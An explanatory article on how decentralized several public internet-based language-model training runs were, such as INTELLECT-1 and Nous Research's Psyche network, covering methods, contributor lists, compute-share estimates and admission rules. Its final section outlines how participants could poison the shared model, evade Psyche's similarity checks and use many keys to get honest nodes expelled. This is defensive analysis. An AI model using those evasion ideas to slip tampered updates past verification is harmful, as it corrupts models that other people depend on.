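# How decentralized the public distributed AI training runs really were

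## What makes a training run decentralized

Distributed training means training one AI model on machines in several places. Developers of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, have traditionally put thousands of specialised chips in one building and connected them with very fast cables. Since 2022, several start-ups and research groups have instead trained language models over the internet, on computers supplied by companies and individuals in different countries. These groups have called the results decentralized, community-driven or permissionless. How well those words fit depends on who supplied the computers, who could join, and who could have stopped the run.

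The published descriptions often leave this open. One example is INTELLECT-1, a model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained in October and November 2024. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, credit "30 independent compute providers" with machines on three continents, and Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Release* presents the run as a demonstration that "community-driven" training can do what only large corporations could do before. These descriptions would fit thirty homes with a gaming computer in each as well as thirty customers renting servers in commercial data centres. INTELLECT-1 was much closer to the second, since it ran on servers with eight data-centre chips each, in up to eight data centres.

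The term "decentralized training" is used for two different things. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a survey by a research group that tracks AI trends, notes that the term makes people think of thousands of small data centres, or individual consumers, pooling their spare computing power. Its author had earlier used the same term for Microsoft and Google, which are linking enormous data centres of their own.

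### How a low-communication run works

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At each training step, the software feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted what came next, and computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the error. This arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A home GPU is a graphics card in a private computer, typically with 8 to 32 gigabytes of memory. Data-centre GPUs are larger and far more expensive. A node is one participant's unit in a run, usually a server with eight data-centre GPUs. A cluster is a group of servers in one place with fast links between them.

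The usual way to train one model on several nodes is to give each node a full copy of the model and a different portion of the text. After every step, the nodes average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. This exchange is quick inside a cluster but far too slow over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which a step takes 4 seconds and the exchange takes 60, so the GPUs spend 6.25% of their time computing and the rest waiting.

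Low-communication training makes the exchange rare. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the method that INTELLECT-1 later used. The method proceeds in rounds. Below, θ is the full list of parameters at the start of a round, k is the number of nodes, and H is the number of steps between exchanges.

1. Every node begins the round with the same model, θ.
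2. Node i trains alone on its own share of the text for H steps and ends with slightly different parameters, θᵢ.
3. The node computes Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. This is its pseudo-gradient, the total change in its copy since the last exchange, and it sends this to the others.
4. The nodes take the average, Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k.
5. Every node applies the same update to the same starting point. In the simplest version, new θ = θ − αΔ, where α sets the size of the update. All nodes now hold an identical model again, and the next round begins.

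Suppose one parameter starts at 5.0, and two nodes move it to 4.6 and 4.8. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.3, and with α = 1 both nodes continue from 4.7. Douillard and colleagues' update also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. With H = 500, the nodes in Kryś and colleagues' example would spend more than 97% of their time computing.

In Douillard and colleagues' main test, the copies drifted apart for hundreds of steps at a time without spoiling the model. Eight nodes with H = 500 reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for conventional training with the same amount of compute and data. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. These were small models, of at most 400 million parameters. Epoch AI infers from later experiments that going from one node to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor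 of 1.5.

INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, used H = 100. Its nodes trained alone for about 38 minutes, then exchanged pseudo-gradients for a median of 103 seconds when all of them were in the United States and 469 seconds when they spanned three continents. Developers also compress what the nodes send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model whose nodes cut traffic by a factor of more than 146 by sending only 64 values from every block of 4,096, in rounded form, and keeping the remainder to add to later rounds.

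Each node in such a run holds the entire model, so a large model needs powerful nodes. The DiLoCo paper describes training on "islands" of neighbouring devices, and *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) likewise describes each copy as training, ideally, on equipment in one place with fast internal links. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Pluralis Research, instead splits the model into a sequence of stages, so a participant needs room for only one stage and a home GPU can be enough.

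The computation is the same whoever owns the nodes. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used a descendant of the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. That run resembles INTELLECT-1 in model size and link speed, since INTELLECT-1's links carried between 0.5 and 4 gigabits per second. But the Google run was not community-driven, because a single company ran it on its own infrastructure.

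### Six questions behind one word

What separates the Google run from a community run therefore lies outside the training method. People who call a run decentralized may have any of six questions in mind:

1. Where do the machines stand? They may share a building, or sit under several governments and on several power grids.
2. Who owns them? Servers on three continents can all belong to one cloud company.
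3. Who pays for them? A sponsor can rent a server by the hour and own no hardware at all. When INTELLECT-1 began, Prime Intellect invited anyone to contribute through its platform, and said that contributing one's own hardware would become easier later.
4. Who may join? The organiser may choose the participants, or publish requirements and accept whoever meets them.
5. What class of hardware is it? A home GPU and a server with eight data-centre GPUs can both appear as one dot on a map of participants.
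6. Who controls the code, the data and the stopping of the run? Somebody picks the text, writes the software, decides which contributions count, and may be able to call a halt.

Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026) argue in *Defining Decentralization* that a claim of decentralization in any computer system has a definite meaning only once the speaker names what is decentralized and how to count its centres, such as by ownership or authority. Machines that are far apart can still have a single centre if they have a single owner. Their running example is federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and a central server combines the results. Engineers commonly call this decentralized because the data stay on the devices, although every update passes through the one server.

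Two invented runs show how far the six answers can come apart.

| Question | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the machines stand? | Three continents | One city |
| Who owns them? | One cloud company | 200 residents |
| Who pays for them? | Thirty sponsors, who rent one server each | One foundation, which pays the residents by the hour |
| Who may join? | Sponsors whom the organiser approves | Anyone with a suitable graphics card |
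| What class of hardware? | Servers with eight data-centre GPUs | Home GPUs |
| Who controls code, data and stopping? | The sponsors, by majority vote | The foundation alone |

Run A is more decentralized in location, payment and control, while Run B is more decentralized in ownership, admission and hardware. It is hard to rank them overall without first deciding which of these properties matter for the purpose at hand. The properties also affect each other. The sponsors of Run A can vote as they please, but the cloud company can switch off all thirty servers. Anyone can join Run B, but only for as long as the foundation allows it.

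Real runs have been just as mixed. Avraham and colleagues call the training of Pluralis-8B, their 8.6-billion-parameter model, permissionless, and most of its 330 contributor nodes, each a single-GPU machine, used consumer GPUs. Yet every node had to join through the Authorizer, a company-controlled service that could later shut a node out by not renewing its credentials. They also write that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

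### Distributed and decentralized training

Kryś and colleagues, writing for a policy audience, found that people used "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably, and proposed separate definitions. They call training distributed when a central entity coordinates it across physically distant pools of computing power, and decentralised when it uses machines that a community provides and has no central coordinator.

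They illustrate this with a grid that sets the number of contributing parties against the number of locations. xAI's Grok 3 has one party and one location. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has one party and many locations, which makes it distributed. INTELLECT-1 has many of both, and they class it as decentralised. The square for many parties in one location contains only a question mark.

The grid is looser than the definition because it counts only parties and places, while the definition also requires that nobody coordinates the training. Kryś and colleagues say that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised. They call a network algorithmically centralised if the copies of the model synchronise through a single server, and operationally centralised if some organisation assigns the work, monitors the nodes and manages resources.

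INTELLECT-1's nodes averaged their pseudo-gradients by passing them around a ring, without a central server, but the run was still centrally managed. Each node sent a signal to a master data store every two seconds, and the system evicted any node that stayed silent for six. When 4 of 12 nodes dropped out at once, Jaghouar and colleagues chose to resume from a saved copy of the model.

The term "decentralized" is clearer if it depends only on who supplies the machines. Distributed training is any training of one model on machines in several places, whoever owns or directs them, and includes Google's four-region run. Decentralized training is distributed training in which independent parties supply the machines, however much or little control they share. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B can therefore both count as decentralized, even though a single company organised each run.

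### Permissionless, censorship-resistant, diffuse

Developers and commentators make three further claims about such runs, and the claims rest on different answers to the six questions.

A run is permissionless if anyone who meets the technical requirements can take part without the organiser's approval. A whitelisted, or permissioned, run is open only to participants the organiser has approved. Lidin and colleagues class INTELLECT-1 as whitelisted and their own Covenant-72B as permissionless. Hardware requirements still limit how many people can join a permissionless run. The Covenant-72B team expected every participant to bring at least eight B200s, a type of NVIDIA data-centre GPU. A participant can also join a run and have no effect on the model. In Covenant-72B, a participant called a validator scored the others' pseudo-gradients and selected which ones to average in each round.

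A censorship-resistant run could continue even if a government, a company or the organiser tried to stop it or exclude participants. This depends mainly on who controls the code and data and who can stop the run. It also depends on who owns the machines, who pays for them and where they are, because a single cloud provider, funder or national court might be able to end the run. Open admission does not guarantee censorship resistance, as Run B shows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to monitor and restrict AI chips, claims that peer-to-peer training has no single point of control that a regulator could target. It cites Kryś and colleagues, who were more guarded and wrote about what a true peer-to-peer network might make possible.

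The last claim is that such runs are diffuse, meaning spread thinly over many small machines. Whether this is true depends on the class of hardware, where the machines are, and, if they are supposed to belong to small actors, who owns them. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) gives a hopeful version of the claim, in which networks of smaller actors train capable models if developers can split the training into pieces that suit consumer hardware. A long list of contributors is weak evidence that a run is diffuse. INTELLECT-1 had thirty contributors but never more than 14 nodes at a time. Each node had eight H100s, so the run peaked at 112 data-centre GPUs.

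## Published contributor lists: INTELLECT-1, GPT-JT and the Nous 15B run

Organisers of distributed runs often thank the people and companies that supplied the computers. These acknowledgements are the easiest way to find out who took part, though some organisers publish much more than others.

The start-up Together published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-JT, an early example from November 2022. Its engineers started from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model by the research collective EleutherAI, and trained it further on 3.53 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Together AI's *Releasing GPT-JT powered by open-source AI* (2022) describes the training as decentralized because the machines had only slow links, of up to 1 gigabit per second. Conventional training would have required each machine to exchange 633 terabytes, which takes about 1,440 hours at that speed. Together cut this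 to 12.7 terabytes with a method that skips exchanges at random.

In the release, Together thanks EleutherAI for its models and text, Google's researchers for two training techniques, and several other groups for data and tests, but it thanks nobody for computers. It identifies the machines only as the "Together Research Computer", without giving their owner, location or number. According to The Decoder's *GPT-JT is an open source GPT-3 alternative with a decentralized approach*, the developers included researchers from ETH Zurich and Stanford, but this doesn't establish whose GPUs they used. The Decoder also quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and writer of the newsletter *Import AI*, who thought GPT-JT suggested a future in which "distributed collectives" pool their computers over poor internet links. Together had shown that training could work over such links, but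 had published no evidence that a collective had pooled its computers to train GPT-JT.

### Thirty contributors and fourteen nodes

Prime Intellect disclosed far more about INTELLECT-1, which it trained from 10 October to 22 November 2024. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the run began with only 4 nodes and used data centres in five countries across North America, Europe and Asia.

The run may not have reached its maximums of 14 nodes, eight data centres and five countries at the same time. Jaghouar and colleagues give speeds for three arrangements (the United States alone, the United States with Europe, and all three continents) but don't say how many days the run spent in each. With 14 nodes and at most eight data centres, some nodes must have shared a data centre.

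The 30 contributors do not match the nodes one to one either. Nodes came and went over the six weeks, so contributors could take turns. But if each contributor had brought a separate node, 26 nodes would have joined after the start, more than one every two days. Jaghouar and colleagues write that they added nodes only "every few days". Perhaps several nodes arrived together, or several contributors paid for the same server one after another. Frequent arrivals would have slowed the run, because the team chose to pause all training for 30 to 60 minutes while a new node downloaded the current model.

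The team also called the same 30 parties "compute providers" in one part of the technical report, "compute sponsors" in another, and "community contributors" on Prime Intellect's page for the finished model. The joining procedure suggests that most of the 30 were sponsors, meaning they paid for machines, rather than providers, who own or run them.

### How a contributor joined

Prime Intellect's documentation listed four steps for contributing to INTELLECT-1. Contributors selected the INTELLECT-1 image, a ready-made software package, from a list on the company's platform. They then rented a server with eight H100s, waited for the installation to finish, and could watch the server's contribution on a public dashboard. A separate section for people who wanted to contribute their own hardware was marked "Coming soon" and included an invitation to sign up for news.

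This narrows the invitation to "anyone" in Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1* launch post, which listed a marketplace for people's own machines among the company's future plans. Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* also reported that, for the time being, the platform was the only way to contribute. So "anyone" meant anyone who could pay for an eight-GPU server by the hour. But Prime Intellect promised that contributing one's own hardware would become easier later, so it is possible that a company with its own H100s connected them directly under a private arrangement. Hyperbolic, a contributor that rents out GPUs, could have done this, but neither it nor Prime Intellect has published the details.

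Prime Intellect mostly rented out servers that other companies owned. In an earlier announcement, it said its platform combined the supply of "leading centralized and decentralized GPU providers". A typical INTELLECT-1 node therefore involved at least three parties: a cloud company that owned the server; Prime Intellect, which resold time on it and ran the training; and a contributor, whose practical role was to choose the image and pay the bill.

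The documentation contains no application form or approval step, which does not quite fit the label "whitelisted" that Lidin and colleagues gave the run. Under the instructions, anyone with a credit card could take part, but only through Prime Intellect's own shop, and the company could have turned a customer away. Every node also had to be on a shared private network that the team set up with the commercial service Tailscale, so nobody could connect a server without the organiser's cooperation.

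### Who the contributors were

Jaghouar and colleagues thank 26 contributors by name at the end of the technical report. Five are recognisable organisations:

- Arcee AI, a San Francisco company that develops small language models
- Autonolas, also known as Olas, a cryptocurrency project for software agents
- Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets
- Hyperbolic, the GPU rental company
- SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry

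The other 21 look like online handles. Ten begin with @, like social media handles, and several of those refer to cryptocurrency, such as @marloXBT and @toptickcrypto. The other eleven include hecataeus, kiteman, klee, NWO and Realtek. The last two could conceivably be institutions, since NWO is the abbreviation of the Dutch national research council and Realtek is a Taiwanese chip maker, but an individual could easily have picked either name.

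About four in five of the listed contributors were pseudonymous. This gives some support to the description "community-driven", since individuals apparently paid for data-centre servers to help train a model that the organiser would give away.

The count of 30 is harder to reproduce. The page for the finished model, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1* (2024), lists 28 "Compute Contributors". Of these, 23 clearly match names in the technical report, allowing for small differences in spelling. Two more, Prime Intellect itself and somebody called Johannes, appear only on the page. The other three have no obvious match in the report, and three names in the report have no obvious match on the page. If these are the same three contributors under different names, the two lists together cover 28 contributors. If they are six different contributors, the total is 31. Prime Intellect's page for a second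 version of the model, which stores its parameters at higher precision, adds "samsja" for a total of 29 names and calls them "Model Contributors".

The additions matter because the contributors are described as "independent". The account samsja also edits Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1* repository, so it probably belongs to a member of staff, and Johannes shares a first name with Johannes Hagemann of Prime Intellect, who co-wrote the technical report. Up to three of the 29 entries may be the organiser or its employees. They may have rented servers on the same terms as everyone else, or the longer list may cover help other than compute. It is unclear whether the 30 "independent" contributors include them.

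Some of the outside organisations were also close partners. The INTELLECT-1 technical report lists three authors from Arcee AI and one from Hugging Face. Both companies count as independent suppliers because neither belonged to Prime Intellect, but they collaborated on the project rather than just joining an open run.

Lists from the start of a run are less reliable than those from the end. At launch, Prime Intellect named seven organisations as compute contributors. Five of them are in the final acknowledgements, but the other two, Schelling AI and the cloud computing marketplace Akash, are on none of the three later lists. They may have withdrawn or contributed under another name.

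### Estimating one contributor's share

Thirty contributors could have given equal amounts, or one could have given nearly everything. Arcee AI seems to be the only one that has published a figure. Atkins, Goddard and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee AI's Role in the INTELLECT-1 Open Source Revolution*, put their company's contribution at 8,200 hours of H100 time. To turn this into a share one needs the total for the run, which Jaghouar and colleagues do not give. Their other figures allow an estimate:

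1. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens, so it needed about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations.
2. An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the precision usual for training. INTELLECT-1's GPUs achieved between 36% of this, when the nodes spanned three continents, and 41%, when all were in the United States. That is 3.6 to 4.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.
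3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 41,000 to 47,000 GPU-hours.
4. Arcee's 8,200 hours would be 17 to 20% of this.

An equal share among thirty would be 3.3%, so on this estimate Arcee gave five or six times as much as the average contributor. (The 8,200 hours must be hours of single GPUs. If they were hours of eight-GPU servers, Arcee would have supplied more than the whole run used.)

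Arcee's true share was probably lower, because the rule of thumb leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the passage. The omission matters because INTELLECT-1 trained on long passages of 8,192 tokens, and the usual formula for utilisation counts attention as useful work. Including attention raises the total by up to 28%, to between 52,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours, and lowers Arcee's share to 14 to 16%.

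The other reason is idle time. One server with eight GPUs runs up 8 × 24 × 42 = 8,064 GPU-hours in 42 days, which is very close to Arcee's figure, so Arcee probably paid for a single server for the entire run. That server would not have been training the whole time. Jaghouar and colleagues report that training was about 80% complete at step 74,700, which implies some 93,000 steps, or 930 rounds of 100. Each round took 38 minutes of training and 2 to 8 minutes of communication, so the run needed only 26 to 30 days at that pace. The remaining 12 to 16 days presumably went on pauses, restarts and slow rounds. If Arcee's server did useful work for only two thirds of its hours, its share of the training falls to about 12%, or 10% with attention included.

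If all 112 GPUs had been present for all 42 days, the total would have been 113,000 GPU-hours and Arcee's share would have been 7%. The run started with 4 nodes, so the real total was well below 113,000.

All of these shares rest on the assumption that Arcee's hours went into the main training run. Some of the hours could instead belong to post-training, the later stage in which developers teach the model to follow instructions, because Arcee did much of that work too. But Atkins and colleagues give the figure before adding that their contributions "didn't end with training", which suggests that the hours are for the main run alone. The close match between the hours and one server running for 42 days also supports this reading.

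A reasonable guess is therefore that Arcee supplied about a tenth of the compute, with 20% as a high estimate. That is a large share for one of thirty contributors, but far from control of the run. The published lists are consistent with very different splits of the rest. If the other four organisations had each kept a server in the run for nearly as long as Arcee, the five together would have supplied around half of the compute, and the 21 pseudonymous contributors would have shared most of the remainder. If those four had each paid for a single day, the pseudonymous contributors could have supplied well over three quarters.

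Prime Intellect had the data to settle how decentralized its run was. During the run, a public leaderboard showed who was supplying the compute. In *Import AI 387*, in October 2024, Clark noted that it listed SemiAnalysis, Hugging Face and Arcee AI as well as individuals. The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents* includes a picture of the dashboard. But Jaghouar and colleagues left the contributors' totals out of the technical report, and Prime Intellect left them off the model's pages. A table of hours per contributor would have been better evidence of decentralization than the lists of names.

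By the same rule of thumb, GPT-JT's extra training took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly one five-hundredth of the number for INTELLECT-1. One of INTELLECT-1's servers could have done it in about half a day.

### The Nous 15B run

In early December 2024, a few days after Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, VentureBeat reported that the start-up Nous Research was training a 15-billion-parameter model on machines at several sites in the United States and Europe. Nous used DisTrO, its own method for reducing the amount of data GPUs exchange, and showed the run's progress live on a website with a map of the sites.

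VentureBeat lists five hardware suppliers for the Nous run: Oracle, Lambda Labs, Northern Data Group, Crusoe Cloud and the Andromeda Cluster. The first four are companies that sell computing from their own data centres. The Andromeda Cluster is a large group of GPUs that two technology investors set up for start-ups. The list includes no individuals or pseudonyms. The GPUs were H100s or similar. The article raises the possibility of hobbyists training large models with DisTrO, but notes that Nous had yet to explore how well the method works on less specialised hardware.

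For INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect named those who paid for the servers but not the cloud companies they rented them from. The Nous list names the hardware companies, but the terms on which they supplied the machines aren't public. VentureBeat calls them partners and their part "contributions", which could mean that they provided the machines for free, offered a discount, or had Nous as an ordinary customer. The terms matter because a start-up that used its own money to rent servers from five cloud companies, to test its software across several sites, could publish the same five names.

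Even so, the run meets a minimal definition of decentralized training because several independent companies supplied the machines. It is weaker evidence of an open community than INTELLECT-1, because the article describes no way for an outsider to join. Nous planned to bring in outsiders with a later network, Psyche, but according to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, that network would also start with a permissioned test.

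### How far to trust a list

The class of hardware is the best-supported fact about these runs. INTELLECT-1's joining instructions and technical report both specify servers with eight H100s. The timings are consistent with this, since 100 steps took the same 38 minutes in all three geographical arrangements, as expected if the servers were alike. A home GPU has far too little memory to have replaced such a server. A company's confirmation of its own part, such as Arcee's, is also good evidence.

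Handles are much weaker evidence of how many people took part. One person can open several accounts, and several people can share one. The three unmatched names on the INTELLECT-1 lists show how easily one contributor could be counted as two. Inflating a list would also have been cheap. If an H100 rented for $2.50 an hour, a plausible price for late 2024, an eight-GPU server cost $20 an hour, and thirty accounts with an hour each would have cost $600. There is no sign that anybody did this, but a reader of the list cannot rule it out. Prime Intellect took the payments, so it may well have known who was behind the handles.

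Jaghouar and colleagues make a case for pooled training that holds even if most of these doubts are right. They argue that the cost of leading models keeps rising, so computing power and research are concentrating in a few companies and states, which creates points of control and a greater risk of misuse. They say open-source work has significantly advanced nearly every technical aspect of AI, but open-source developers have not yet gathered enough compute to catch up with the largest closed laboratories. If many parties can add machines to the same run, they might reach a scale that none of them could reach alone. The paper's main precedent is Bitcoin, whose network grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years.

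This argument applies almost as well to rented servers as to owned ones, because money is the scarce resource. INTELLECT-1 depended on up to 30 sponsors, and no single sponsor could end it by leaving, whereas a company that trains a model alone can stop whenever its managers lose interest. The sponsors' decisions also affected the model somewhat, because Jaghouar and colleagues chose a training schedule that let them set the number of tokens according to how much compute the sponsors contributed.

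INTELLECT-1 was small enough that one start-up could have paid for it, so pooling compute demonstrated the approach but wasn't necessary. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, even the ceiling of 113,000 hours comes to about $280,000, and the lower estimates come to little more than $100,000. The run was also far from comparable to Bitcoin. At 700 watts each, its 112 H100s draw about 78 kilowatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of 10 gigawatts. Bitcoin's miners also earn coins for their work, while INTELLECT-1's contributors were sponsors, and Prime Intellect listed "new economic incentives" as a future plan in its release post.

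The number of contributors did not immediately grow much. Soon after Prime Intellect began training the 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 in April 2025, Clark (2025) checked the public tracker and found 18 distinct contributors in America, Australia and northern Europe.

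## Admission rules: the whitelist on the Psyche network

A run's admission rules, and the software that applies them, show who could have joined, which a contributor list does not. Nous Research published both the rules and the software for Psyche, the network it developed alongside its 15B run. In 2025 it used Psyche to train a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience.

### An open network with a closed start

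Nous announced Psyche on 27 January 2025, according to OAK Research's *Nous Research and Psyche, the open-source, decentralized AI revolution*. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* described a network that would combine very different GPUs, from the H100 down to the 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers. The company expected to draw on idle equipment in data centres, but also promised to host consumer GPUs and mentioned hobbyists among the likely participants. Solana would coordinate the work. It is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single one can rewrite it. Nous said the network would make training "fault-tolerant and censorship-resistant".

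In the same announcement, Nous wrote that Psyche would start as a testnet, a trial version of the network, and that "Testnet compute will be whitelisted". The company would screen compute suppliers centrally at first and move to a permissionless network "over time", but it gave no date or condition for the change. It invited people who wanted to help train a model to get in touch by email.

These rules applied to Consilience, which Nous later described as its first training run on the testnet.

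Press coverage distinguished less clearly between the plan and the current rules. SiliconANGLE's *Nous Research raises $50M for decentralized AI training led by Paradigm* (2025) said that users could commit idle computing power from consumer and industrial graphics cards, but did not mention the screening. LambdaClass, which helped develop Psyche, describes the system in *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* as "designed to allow anyone to contribute". That was accurate about the design, but a reader could easily take it for a description of the testnet.

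### How the coordinating program works

Psyche's coordinator is a smart contract, meaning a program that runs on a blockchain. It keeps the list of participants and moves the run from one phase to the next. In the architecture post that introduced Consilience, Nous Research divides training into "epochs" of, for example, 500 steps, and nodes can join or leave between them. An epoch proceeds as follows:

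1. The coordinator waits until a minimum number of nodes has connected.
2. New nodes download the current model, either from Hugging Face or from other participants. If too many nodes drop out, the coordinator goes back to waiting.
3. The coordinator supplies a random number that determines which text each node trains on. The nodes compute their updates and send them directly to each other, not through the blockchain.
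4. Some of the nodes, called witnesses, report to the coordinator that the others have delivered their results.
5. At the end of the epoch, some nodes save a copy of the model, and the cycle starts again.

The coordinator can also remove a node during an epoch if enough other nodes report that it has stopped responding. Other nodes then redo its share of the text.

The architecture post explains how a node connects, but not where in this sequence approval happens, who may add a supplier to the whitelist, or how the contract recognises an approved machine. According to Nous Research, Psyche's design allows either any participant or only "a subset of trusted actors" to train a model.

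The use of a blockchain is therefore weak evidence that admission was open, because a smart contract can enforce a whitelist just as automatically as it can accept everyone. The public ledger is useful because it makes the record of a run harder to alter in secret, but it doesn't open a whitelisted run to other participants.

The same applies to a stronger claim that Nous Research made when Consilience ended. The company wrote in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that smart contracts coordinated its new runs "with no human intermediary". This may well be true of routine work, such as assigning text and dropping crashed nodes, but people at Nous decided to screen suppliers and decided what the network would train next.

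### The machines behind Consilience

Nous named the five suppliers of the 15B run, but in the architecture and closing posts it named none for Consilience and did not give the number of machines. The hardware requirement is clearer, because Nous chose the model's size to fit on "a single H/DGX", meaning one of NVIDIA's servers with eight data-centre GPUs.

A home GPU had far too little memory for the training run. At the usual two bytes per parameter, 40 billion parameters take up 80 gigabytes before the software stores anything else training needs. The 5090, the largest gaming card of 2025, has 32 gigabytes. Nous said the finished model could run on a 3090, an older gaming card with 24 gigabytes, but running a model takes much less memory than training it, and developers can shrink a finished model by storing its parameters less precisely.

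The owner of a new 5090 asked about this on the Nous forum, in the thread *Doing a new 5090 build what are the odds we get to...* Someone replied on behalf of the project that Nous was "onboarding groups with 64 H100s for now", in eight servers with eight GPUs each, and would accommodate smaller contributions over time. Another user then asked whether there would be a whitelist or a limit on the number of contributors, but nobody in the thread answered.

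The thread was last active in October 2025, so the answer could refer to Consilience or to one of the runs that followed it. Either way, 64 H100s is far more than the technical minimum of one server, and a person could have met that minimum and still been too small for Nous. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the price assumed above for INTELLECT-1, 64 H100s cost about $3,800 a day, compared with $480 for the single server that an INTELLECT-1 sponsor had to rent.

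People may also have been able to take part through a "mining pool", which the user who asked about a whitelist said had filled up quickly. In cryptocurrency, this term usually means a group whose members combine their resources and share the proceeds. It is unclear from the forum posts whether members of Psyche's pool supplied machines or money, and users seem to have been unsure of the rules. In *Mining Pool Contributions*, arcenio (2025) answered another user with "I think so" and pointed to something a team member had written a few days earlier. If the pool took money, small contributors could have helped to pay for Consilience without contributing their own computers.

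The number of machines can be roughly estimated from the size of the job. Nous Research planned to train on 20 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used for INTELLECT-1, this takes 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, 80 times as many as INTELLECT-1 needed. The Psyche Foundation, a non-profit whose Hugging Face account holds the models, last updated the untrained starting version of Consilience on 30 April 2025 and the latest trained version on 14 August, 106 days later. If each H100 performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about what INTELLECT-1's achieved, the run would have needed the following:

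| Tokens processed | H100-hours | Average number of H100s over 106 days | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 170,000 | 66 | 1 |
| 5 trillion | 830,000 | 330 | 5 |
| 20 trillion (the plan) | 3.3 million | 1,310 | 20 |

Nous Research's closing post gives some reason to think that the run passed the first row. In it, the company called Consilience the largest distributed pre-training run ever by both parameters and dataset size, which would put it above INTELLECT-1's 1 trillion tokens. This isn't conclusive, because Nous had made much the same claim at the start, when it could only have meant the planned dataset. The run seems unlikely to have reached the last row, which would have required well over a thousand H100s for the whole period, and Nous did not say that it had finished the 20 trillion tokens.

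If the total was nearer 1 trillion, a single group of the size Nous was admitting could have supplied nearly all of the computing power. The rules let Nous choose the participants and required them to have data-centre servers, but there could have been one supplier or twenty.

### Why an organiser would whitelist

Every node's update changes the shared model, so a faulty machine can send nonsense by accident, and a malicious participant can send updates designed to damage the model or teach it something. Once participants earn rewards, some will also be tempted to send plausible-looking numbers without doing the work. Karan Malhotra, a co-founder of Nous, told Fortune that the company saw contributed computing power "less as a donation but more as a transaction", as SiliconANGLE reported.

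Psyche's witnesses offer only limited protection. They record deliveries in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that can show an item is almost certainly in a set. This confirms that a node sent its result, but to check whether the result is correct, another node has to repeat the calculation and compare.

Comparing nodes' results is hard because two honest nodes rarely get identical answers. Nous Research gives two reasons. The first is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. GPUs may add numbers in different orders, and these small differences build up over billions of operations. The second reason is that nodes on Psyche exchange compressed updates and never average their full models, so their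 copies differ slightly to begin with.

Nous therefore proposed to check whether two results are similar enough, using three measures:

- The Jaccard index measures how much two sets overlap. If two nodes each select 64 values to send and 48 of these are the same, the index is 48 / (64 + 64 − 48) = 0.6. An attacker could keep the right elements and shuffle their order.
- The Manhattan distance adds up the sizes of all the differences between two lists of numbers. An attacker could make one difference larger and another smaller, which leaves the total unchanged.
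- The Hamming distance counts the positions at which two lists differ. On its own, it might miss a result that is similar but slightly rearranged.

A cheating node would have to pass all three tests at once. The thresholds are hard to set because strict ones would reject honest nodes, while loose ones would let an attacker push the model slightly in the same direction at every step. Nous wrote that how much influence an attacker could gain this way still needed to be measured, and that a practical implementation of verification was "still an open problem".

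Checking also takes computing power. Repeating every calculation would double the computation. Repeating a random 5% would add only 5%, and a node that sent 20 bad results would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of having at least one checked. But this only helps if the check can detect a bad result and being caught has consequences. Nodes on Psyche identify themselves with cryptographic keys that they generate for free, so on an open network an expelled participant could return under a new key. One party could also register many keys and, with enough of them, report honest nodes as crashed until the coordinator removed them.

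A whitelist avoids most of these problems. A cloud company that Nous has approved has a reputation and perhaps a contract to lose, and it can't easily come back under another name. This makes deliberate cheating much less attractive, though the company's machines can still make mistakes.

Slow nodes are the other reason for the whitelist. Nous Research warned that hardware on the testnet would have to deliver its work "within a reasonable timeframe". This matters more on Psyche than it did for INTELLECT-1 because, by Nous's own account, Psyche's nodes exchange compressed results at every step, although SiliconANGLE reported that they don't have to coordinate that often. The nodes compute the next step while the previous results are still travelling, which hides ordinary internet delays but doesn't help much if one machine takes ten times as long as the rest to do the calculation. Identical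 servers from approved suppliers avoid the problem, although a speed test could also have excluded slow machines without judging their owners.

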